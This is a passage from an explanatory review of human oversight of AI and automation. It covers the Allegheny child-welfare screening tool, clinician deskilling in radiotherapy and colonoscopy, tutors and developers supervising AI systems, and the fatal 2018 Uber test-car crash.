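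In April 2022, just before the paper was due to appear at a conference, the county sent the researchers an updated dataset and advised them to exclude different cases. The original dataset had sometimes listed one child under several identities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated all their results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

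| Who decides | Original: Black / white | Original gap | Updated: Black / white | Updated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% / 41.2% | 11.3 points | 50.5% / 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% / 51.0% | 20.0 points | 67.9% / 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% / 52.8% | 9.0 points | 50.2% / 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The main finding held, but the new data weaken one justification for the threshold of 15. Cheng and colleagues had chosen it partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers actually made, but in the updated data it would have led to considerably more. A stricter threshold narrows the gap but does not close it. If only the children with the mandatory label had been investigated, the updated figures imply rates of 32.5 and 20.8 per cent, a gap of 11.7 points.

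A bias audit that applied the threshold of 15 to stored scores would therefore report a gap two and a half times as large as the one families experienced. People don't always reduce an algorithm's disparities, so auditors couldn't correct for this by assuming that they do. Cheng and colleagues contrast their result with the economist Alex Albright's study of bail decisions, in which judges overruled a risk score in ways that widened the racial gap.

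### How the workers narrowed the gap

In July 2021, the team observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's intake office. The workers thought aloud as they handled reports in sessions of about three hours. They considered each report as a whole, using details from the call as well as the records, and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

In its account of the study, GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs. The worker considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the present. A score based on county records may not make that distinction. If Black parents are more likely to have old records of this kind, workers who discount those records will narrow the racial gap even if they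 aren't thinking about race.

The workers also don't seem to have been trying to balance the numbers. For 22.3 per cent of the Black children reported in the original data, the algorithm would have investigated but the workers did not. The totals imply that for about another 13 per cent, the workers investigated but the algorithm would not have.

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, a companion paper, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that workers decided how far to rely on the score by drawing on knowledge of the family that the model lacked and on their beliefs about what the tool did well. Pressure from the organisation over how often they disagreed with the tool also influenced them, as did their awareness that its predictions did not match the question they had to answer.

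These interviews suggest why the gap was narrower but could not have measured it. Each worker sees one family at a time and cannot perceive a difference of ten percentage points across thousands of children. The interviews and the decisions in the data were also about three years apart, and the county changed the tool in between. The researchers showed workers statistics on the racial disparities before asking how they ensured fairness, which may have encouraged flattering explanations. Nobody counted how often workers discounted an old conviction, so it is unknown how much of the difference this habit explains.

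### What counted as a correct decision

The updated data reversed the team's result on accuracy. They had counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the algorithm alone was more accurate than the workers in the original data, by 51.0 per cent to 46.5, but less accurate in the updated data, by 48.4 per cent to 50.4. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which was more accurate. In both analyses, the workers' accuracy differed less between Black and white children than the algorithm's did.

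Better data would not remove the underlying problem, because the decision whether to investigate affects the outcome. If nobody investigates a report, the child is less likely to enter foster care and perhaps more likely to be reported again. When the algorithm and the workers disagreed, the researchers could observe only what happened after the workers' choice.

The workers were also trying to decide whether a report called for an investigation now, which is not what the tool predicts. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging the workers by the tool's targets to scoring players at "a game they are not actually playing". Foster care serves much the same purpose here as the radiologists' labels did at Urbanside. It is recorded and easy to count, so it serves as a proxy for harm to a child, which nobody can observe directly.

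### When the scores were wrong

Giving workers false scores about real children as an experiment would be unethical, but a software fault had a similar effect. For more than a year after the launch, faulty database queries fed the models some wrong inputs, often a zero where a family had a record. As a result, the scores staff saw were sometimes wrong, though usually only slightly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared staff decisions with both the scores shown and the scores the models should have produced.

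Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases that carried the mandatory label on screen, but only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. When investigators visited the families whose scores were too low, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Staff were worse at discounting scores that were too high than at compensating for scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale.

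The workers could have produced this pattern without noticing any errors, just by reading the records and listening to the caller before deciding. But they had not simply ignored the tool. Among children whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 per cent.

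De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but they suggest two likely reasons. The workers could still open the original records, which were correct even when the models' inputs were not, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool did not explain its scores, and the researchers were unsure whether explanations would have helped. Seeing a list of inputs might have helped workers notice the fault, but it might also have led them to think they no longer needed to read the records.

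An accuracy test on correctly calculated scores would have missed this fault, because it occurred only in live use. Interviews might have missed it too, since workers could work around wrong scores without knowing they were wrong.

### Later evaluations and the tool's status

The county never intended the algorithm to decide alone. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that Cheng's comparison is purely theoretical. They compared decisions made with the tool to those staff had made before it was introduced. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have a stake in the result.

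The data cover 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After its introduction, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, mainly because of changes in high-risk cases. The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

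These estimates assume that no other change at the time affected the treatment of Black and white families differently. For removals, the researchers checked this using abuse reports, which the county investigates whatever the score, and got similar results. They had no such comparison for the decision to investigate. In Stapleton and colleagues' figures, the gap in investigations changed much less, from 7.8 to 7.1 points, but those figures count children instead of reports and cover a shorter period.

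Cheng's team credits the workers with reducing the algorithm's racial disparity. The algorithm alone would have produced a large gap because more Black children had high scores. Rittenhouse's team credits the algorithm with reducing disparity in the workers' decisions. It estimates that before the tool was introduced, workers were 6 points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child even when the underlying risk score was the same. Both teams can be right, since the score may have made workers treat similar cases more alike while their own judgement kept them from following it completely.

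A field experiment elsewhere offers some support. In *Better Together* (2025), the economists Grimon and Mills randomised child protection workers' access to a risk score and found that access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. But only 4 per cent of the children in that system were Black, compared with about half of reports in Allegheny. The score may also have helped in a different way, since the benefit in Allegheny was among high-risk children.

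Children's needs may differ between groups, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also measured errors, using later removals as the test. They found that missed cases and unnecessary investigations both became less common for Black and white children. This is better evidence than the gap alone, although a removal is itself a decision by the child protection system and the courts.

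The county has revised the tool several times. The third version, introduced in 2019, was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues published in July 2026, and it predicts only removal from the home. In the highest-risk cases, screeners now see a notice recommending an investigation rather than a number, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that experience of working without the tool had helped earlier screeners compensate for its mistakes. Screeners hired since August 2016 have always had the tool, so they may lack that experience.

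## Months of overseeing AI: radiation oncology, teaching and software

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of cancer specialists at a North American hospital system during the first twelve months of routine use of an AI treatment planner. Many of them had years of practice before it arrived, unlike Allegheny's newer screeners. Planning became 15 per cent faster, but some specialists felt their own judgement weakening. A senior oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting," and the paper calls the effect "intuition rust".

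### An AI planner in radiation oncology

Radiation oncologists treat cancer by aiming radiation at a tumour. The dose must be high enough to kill the tumour but low enough elsewhere to spare healthy organs, and nobody can undo it. The oncologist directs the patient's care, a medical physicist looks after the machines, and a dosimetrist works out the treatment plan. Several quite different plans may be valid for the same patient, so assessors cannot measure a planner's accuracy against a single right answer.

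The hospital system had five sites. Its commercial planning software, which the researchers call RadPlan, generated a first plan that staff could review and change. The 42 participants were 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. Over the year, the researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 think-aloud sessions, in which participants said what they were thinking as they worked.

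Access took a long time to arrange because many clinicians believed that AI would sideline or replace them, and they saw the researchers as representatives of AI. The team spent months advising on AI projects at the hospital before the clinicians trusted them.

In the workshops, participants drew stick-figure comics about their changing relationship with RadPlan. Some said the drawings captured things they couldn't put into words. The participants didn't want colleagues to recognise their handwriting, so they had an AI program and an artist redraw the pictures. The published strip combines panels by different people in an order the group agreed on. It begins with enthusiasm about faster planning and ends with a specialist asking "what am I?"

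Ehsan and colleagues analysed their material with grounded theory, a method of building an explanation from field data instead of testing one chosen in advance. Researchers label each passage of a transcript, often in the speaker's own words; "rubber stamping" was one such label. They compare each new passage with earlier ones under the same label, revise the labels, and group them into broader categories that form the explanation. The team worked through 63 hours of recordings and discussed the labels with clinicians in eight meetings. Grounded theory suits a problem that nobody has yet defined, since a survey about speed and errors would not have included questions about rusting intuition. However, the method can't show how common the problem is.

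### Three stages of erosion

The researchers describe a decline in three stages. They call the first "asymptomatic effects", meaning changes in behaviour that don't affect the usual performance figures. One dosimetrist used to draft three or four candidate plans by hand, but after seeing RadPlan's plan she often stopped at one or two, saying, "It looks good enough." No errors followed, and the plans remained acceptable.

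Staff relied on the software most in routine cases. One senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, but less experienced colleagues sometimes trusted it in complex cases too. A physicist said the software's suggestions had all begun to look right, even when they weren't perfect. An administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

A dosimetrist who drafts fewer alternatives because the first plan is already good may be working efficiently. The change matters if drafting alternatives was how she noticed weak plans or kept in practice, but the hospital would hardly notice either loss while the AI worked well. In the earlier example of an AI that misses 10 per cent of cases, suppose that the person checking every all-clear comes to miss 40 per cent of cases instead of 20. If their errors are independent, the pair's miss rate rises only from 2 to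 4 per cent. When the AI is out of service and the person works alone, the miss rate is 40 per cent instead of 20.

The second stage, "chronic harms", began about six months in. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. At one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to produce a plan without the AI. They managed, but they took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. One physicist said he sometimes doubted his own view when he disagreed with the software.

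A minority took precautions. One specialist made at least one plan a week without RadPlan, much as Bainbridge had recommended in 1983 for plant operators. A physicist organised a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted what RadPlan would produce before they ran it, and the closest guess won a coffee.

The third stage, "identity commoditization", is the fear of becoming an interchangeable supervisor of a machine. Early in the year, staff described RadPlan as a teammate or an assistant. Later, some feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers". Several thought managers might come to see them as just expensive supervisors for the AI. No manager acted on such a view during the study, so the evidence for this stage is limited to what staff feared. The fear could still affect oversight, because people who believe their judgement no longer counts have less reason to use it.

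### How well the study supports the claim

Nobody tested the dosimetrists' manual planning before RadPlan arrived, so there is no baseline for the claim that they got worse. The workshop exercise was informal and timed a couple of people. The study also had no control group, and staff might have felt less sure of themselves after a year of heavier caseloads or changing treatment standards even without AI. The researchers could have separated the software's effect from the effects of these other changes if the hospital had introduced RadPlan at its five sites at different times and timed dosimetrists on the same standard cases at each.

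The study tracked individuals less closely than its number of interviews suggests. The paper's list of participants marks 24 people as interviewed, so each was apparently interviewed once. Eight interviews took place in the second and third months, ten in the middle of the year and six near the end. The researchers could follow some people through the workshops and observations, but the interviews mostly compare different people at different times. The comic strip is a composite, so it doesn't show that any one specialist went through all three stages.

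The researchers also changed the software when staff raised concerns, adding a "Social Transparency" layer that showed who had made earlier treatment decisions, what they had decided, when and why. Staff were already reviewing its records at the workshop in month six, so the loss of skill that dosimetrists reported in month nine came after a change meant to keep them engaged. The loss might have been greater without the layer, or it might have been the same. Several participants said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI helped them resist following it blindly, but nobody measured whether they did.

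Participants also had a stake in the answer. One oncologist said the new records showed that the AI had missed 23 violations of dose limits in a month, and the team used the records to argue successfully against a staff cut. That is a legitimate use of evidence, and the violations are a reason to take the clinicians' worries seriously. But staff whose jobs may depend on showing that they are still needed have a motive to stress what the AI takes away. The paper also labels some participants carelessly. It lists twelve physicists but attributes remarks to a thirteenth and a fourteenth, which makes it harder to tell how many people said what.

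The change in the dosimetrist's drafting is stronger evidence than the general claim of lost skill, because a researcher saw her stop after one or two plans. The study gives good reason to suspect deskilling and suggests what to measure, but it doesn't show how much skill anyone lost.

Ehsan and colleagues then proposed safeguards, including alerts for instant approvals, regular practice without the AI and a list of tasks that nobody should automate. Seven new healthcare participants and ten people from software teams tried the proposals on invented scenarios. They liked the proposals, but a workshop can't show whether such measures preserve skill.

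### Endoscopists without their AI

Researchers in Poland did measure performance without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can develop into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

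Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether they used AI, as Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, so they were not reserving it for patients they thought difficult.

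The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but its size is uncertain. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

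The colonoscopy study was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a change in the patients, a seasonal difference or some other trend could have contributed to the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised a more specific objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Doctors performing almost three-quarters more examinations may have been tired or rushed, and the study can't separate the effect of that workload from any effect of AI.

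Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI. Researchers using eye tracking had earlier found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when detection software was running. A doctor who is used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen might search less actively on days without the software. If so, the Polish doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had picked up a habit of looking less, which they might lose quite quickly. Budzyń and colleagues compared detection rates, which can't distinguish between this habit and a loss of skill at recognising adenomas.

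### The Norwegian trial

A later trial supports the more hopeful explanation, though not decisively. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

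| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, that group's detection rate after the AI was removed was about the same as before they had it. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed throughout. Three of them did worse in the last phase than in the first, and three did better.

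Pedersen and colleagues explain why the two results may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients in the same weeks. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that planned to give up its AI, but would offer little reassurance to one that uses it on most days and occasionally has to manage without it.

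The trial was also not a strict replication. It counted larger polyps of any kind instead of adenomas, so it would have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors was wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, close to the drop in Poland. Some less experienced doctors performed only a few examinations in the last phase, and one performed just 14. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the second was not entirely independent of the first.

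Other results are also evidence against a general decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI held steady for three years after AI was introduced, although doctors also gain experience over that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. The 2026 review found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Together, these results make a short-term drop in unassisted performance plausible but do not prove a lasting loss of skill.

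### Four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer needs more than skill. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions, all of which a person must meet to do that reliably.

| Condition | The overseer ... | An overseer who fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | can change what the system does or what follows from it | presses a stop button that doesn't work |
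| Epistemic access | knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | can't tell a faulty output from a sound one |
| Self-control | can choose a course of action and carry it out | is too exhausted to keep paying attention |
| Fitting intentions | wants to reduce the risk | can't be bothered, or has a reason to let the harm happen |

On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. Effective oversight requires both this responsibility and the right intentions. So an organisation can't make someone responsible just by naming them as the overseer. If the stop button doesn't work, or the job is too dull for any normal person to stay alert, the overseer may be blamed for harm they couldn't have prevented. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human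 control.

An assessor can learn much about causal power by testing the controls, and about epistemic access by checking what the display shows and whether the overseer understands it. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer's own mind, and an overseer may be distracted even when the stop button works. In Sterz and colleagues' table of 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, the five features of technical design, such as explanations and options to intervene, affect only causal power and epistemic access. Self-control and intentions depend on factors such as exhaustion, motivation, training and job design. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals mostly with causal power and epistemic access.

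Some factors can either improve or weaken oversight. People who have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but an overseer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. Paperwork does not always have this effect, since Allegheny's supervisors still overrode the mandatory label fairly often.

Sterz and colleagues reached the four conditions by argument, not experiment. They deliberately used words like "sufficient" and "fitting" without saying how much of each condition is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is closer to what the public cares about, but serious harm may be so rare that an organisation would wait years for a result. In the meantime, it can at least check whether its overseers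 are awake and think the job is worth doing.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

At Saarland University in Germany, eight tutors on a statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises. Their job was to read finished, anonymised conversations and write down how the assistant should have behaved differently. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports three months of action research with these tutors. In action research, researchers study a workplace, change something to address its problems and then study what happens. The team sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

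A poor answer from the assistant might confuse a student or give away the solution to an exercise, but it wouldn't injure anyone. The study is still relevant to safety-critical work because the tutors relied on sampling, as organisations that run AI systems on a large scale are likely to do. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far too many for the tutors to follow as they happened, so the tutors read a sample afterwards. Each had to review at least five conversations a week. If every interaction was a separate conversation and no two tutors read the same one, the minimum over twelve weeks would have covered 480, or about 19 per cent.

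The tutors had enough freedom and found the workload manageable, but they disliked the repetition, calling the task boring, tedious and "like a chore". They also didn't know whether their comments made any difference. For most of the term the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before using them to change the assistant. One tutor said the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. As the term went on, oversight came up less and less in the weekly meetings.

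The tutors also felt cut off from the students. In the rest of their job they could see someone begin to understand a problem, but in the logs they read the words of students they couldn't identify, about exercises those students had already finished.

The work design approach behind the study predicts this kind of trouble. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had earlier run workshops on a similar task and concluded, in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, that overseers need work that is stimulating, lets them master something, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. In Sterz's terms, the tutors had little causal power, which undermined their intentions, because it is hard to stay committed to writing feedback that nobody seems to use.

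### What a better interface could fix

In week nine, the researchers gave the tutors a new interface. Tutors could now filter conversations by length and other features, save them for later, and share interesting ones with other tutors. They could also message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions once, mainly to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing.

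Tutors liked the filter because it let them concentrate on the most interesting conversations. Sharing conversations gave them a sense of community, and they had already been passing anonymised ones to one another through private channels. All but one felt more competent at the task after the changes. But the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, and the work was still repetitive.

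The tutors praised the sharing feature in their comments, but when the questionnaire asked about connection with other people, all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact had made the tutors more aware of how much contact they lacked. With only eight tutors, the ratings could also have changed for reasons unrelated to the interface, such as the approaching end of term. The tutors had the new features for only about three weeks.

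The tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant ought to behave, a problem no interface could have solved. One tutor noticed having marked something as a fault in one conversation and judged it the opposite way in another. Software can show two tutors that they disagree, but somebody with authority over the course has to decide how much help is too much, or the standard will depend on which tutor opens the conversation.

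Some tutors found the task more rewarding because they learned from the assistant's answers. But Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer who learns from the AI what a good answer looks like may become less able to judge the AI independently.

The findings only partly fit Sterz's division between technical design and the overseer's state of mind, since a simple filter made the work more stimulating for some tutors. Still, the tutors' most persistent complaint was about what happened to their feedback after they sent it. Higher stakes in a hospital or a power station might keep overseers more motivated than these tutors were, but would not make the logs less repetitive.

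### Developers who supervise coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out programming tasks by itself, including editing files and running programs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised such agents. Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

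Much of the supervision took place before the agent started. Developers wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete. They drafted a plan with it and divided the job into small pieces, sometimes writing the most important lines of code themselves. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make a technical decision in one part and forget it hours later in another.

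The developers seldom watched the agent at work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small and soon finished. Intervening was often not worth the trouble either. One developer found that an agent that had gone wrong didn't recover when corrected, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Bainbridge had called monitoring a faster machine in real time impossible, and these developers had largely replaced it with planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards.

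Reviewing was also difficult because the developers hadn't written the code. One who wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, spent quite a while working out how the program was put together. Whenever an agent fixed one fault, the developer also had to reread everything in case the agent had altered something else. Developers used four shortcuts to save time.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | When it fails |
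|---|---|---|
| Check the plan instead of the code | The agent did what it had planned | The agent departs from the plan halfway through |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests cover everything important | Nobody thought to test the faulty case |
| Skim the changes and the agent's summary | Serious mistakes are easy to see | The mistake is a small one in a long file |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent knows more than the developer | The developer can't recognise a wrong answer |

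Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is partly fair, because a developer who read every line several times might lose the time the agent had saved. The developers also varied how closely they supervised the agent. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, and another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

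But some of the checks depend on the agent itself. If it misunderstands the task and writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass. The software developers in Ehsan's later workshop invented a case in which AI-written billing code passed its tests but rounded pennies the wrong way. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but much weaker if they tend to make the same ones, as with the human and AI readers in the earlier calculation.

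Careful review is also less reliable when the reviewer doesn't know the subject well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month before, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". The developer had the power to reject the code, the patience to read it and the intention to do the job properly, but lacked the knowledge to judge it, which is a failure of epistemic access.

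The researchers relied on developers' own accounts, which may be unreliable, and did not watch them work or examine their code, so the interviews can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. The developers were also enthusiasts at well-resourced companies and mostly gave their agents small tasks. When an agent works unattended for hours, its supervisor has much more to monitor and far more unfamiliar code to review at the end.

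## Test drivers in self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was responsible for watching the road and taking over if the software failed. She had a few seconds to intervene, whereas developers who supervise coding agents can usually review the work afterwards.

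### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timings below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
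| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
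| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver has taken over | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time its classification changed, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to watch for them.

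The engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause also gave the driver time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash when the pause ended, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road one loop earlier. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

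Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at. A camera filmed her putting a phone in the console before the drive, and a streaming service's records show that her account played a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no input at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was reading a staff messaging app on a work phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

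### How Uber changed the job

Uber originally put two people in each test car. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the person at the wheel called out what was ahead, such as a cyclist or a stop sign, and the other used a laptop to check that the software had detected it. The routine tested the software and also gave the driver a reason to keep looking at the road.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person and replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars, and told Wired that cost was not a factor. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Operators told Wired that working alone for hours made it harder to resist their phones. They also said they lost concentration more easily as the cars improved, which is the complacency Bainbridge had described in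 industrial plants.

Adam Caplinger, an Uber operator in Pittsburgh, photographed something at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers then showed him a video in which he kept typing after the car had started moving, which he did not remember doing. Uber fired him. The designer of Uber's poster against phone use also lost his job, for taking a picture of an aircraft's trail.

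Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. More operators probably broke the rule, since managers seldom reviewed the video and usually did so only after someone reported a colleague. Vasquez's supervisor had never watched a recording of her at work. Vasquez had no disciplinary record and had received a bonus for her performance in late 2017.

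Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to restore the second operator. He also suggested a much smaller fleet.

Uber had also removed a technical safeguard. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes were not designed to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre also found in track tests that the standard car would have stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber's engineers solved the radar problem by changing a frequency,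 and the company put a second person back in the car.

### Who took the blame

Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber. The company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

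Elish, the anthropologist who also studied Sepsis Watch, offers a way to understand this outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level they needed to know, so they inferred it from a misleading reading. Newspapers nonetheless blamed human error.

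Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while showing technicians that it had delivered no dose. Investigators spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer's software before the accidents became widely known. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before the causes are known. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

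The case only partly fits Elish's idea, however, because Vasquez did not merely take the blame for somebody else's mistake. The operators at Three Mile Island were looking at their instruments, which gave misleading readings. Vasquez had a working brake and a clear view, and the rules barred her from using a phone. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power, and would have had epistemic access if she had looked up. Even on her lawyers' account, she was reading messages when her main task was to watch the road.

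Uber, not Vasquez, decided to have operators work alone, disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and leave the camera recordings unwatched. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, supervision of operators and measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, argues that the agency's conclusion contradicts its own analysis, because a person supervising a self-driving car can't perform like someone who is driving. This is a fair objection to the estimate of two to four seconds, which assumed an attentive driver, but a less persuasive defence of looking away for 26 seconds.

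The technology was also blamed. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, the NTSB criticised the software in detail, and Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020. Elish's concept describes the criminal case better than the public reaction as a whole. Prosecutors could point to one person who had broken a clear rule, whereas responsibility for the job's design was spread across a company.

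### Twenty-six safety drivers in China

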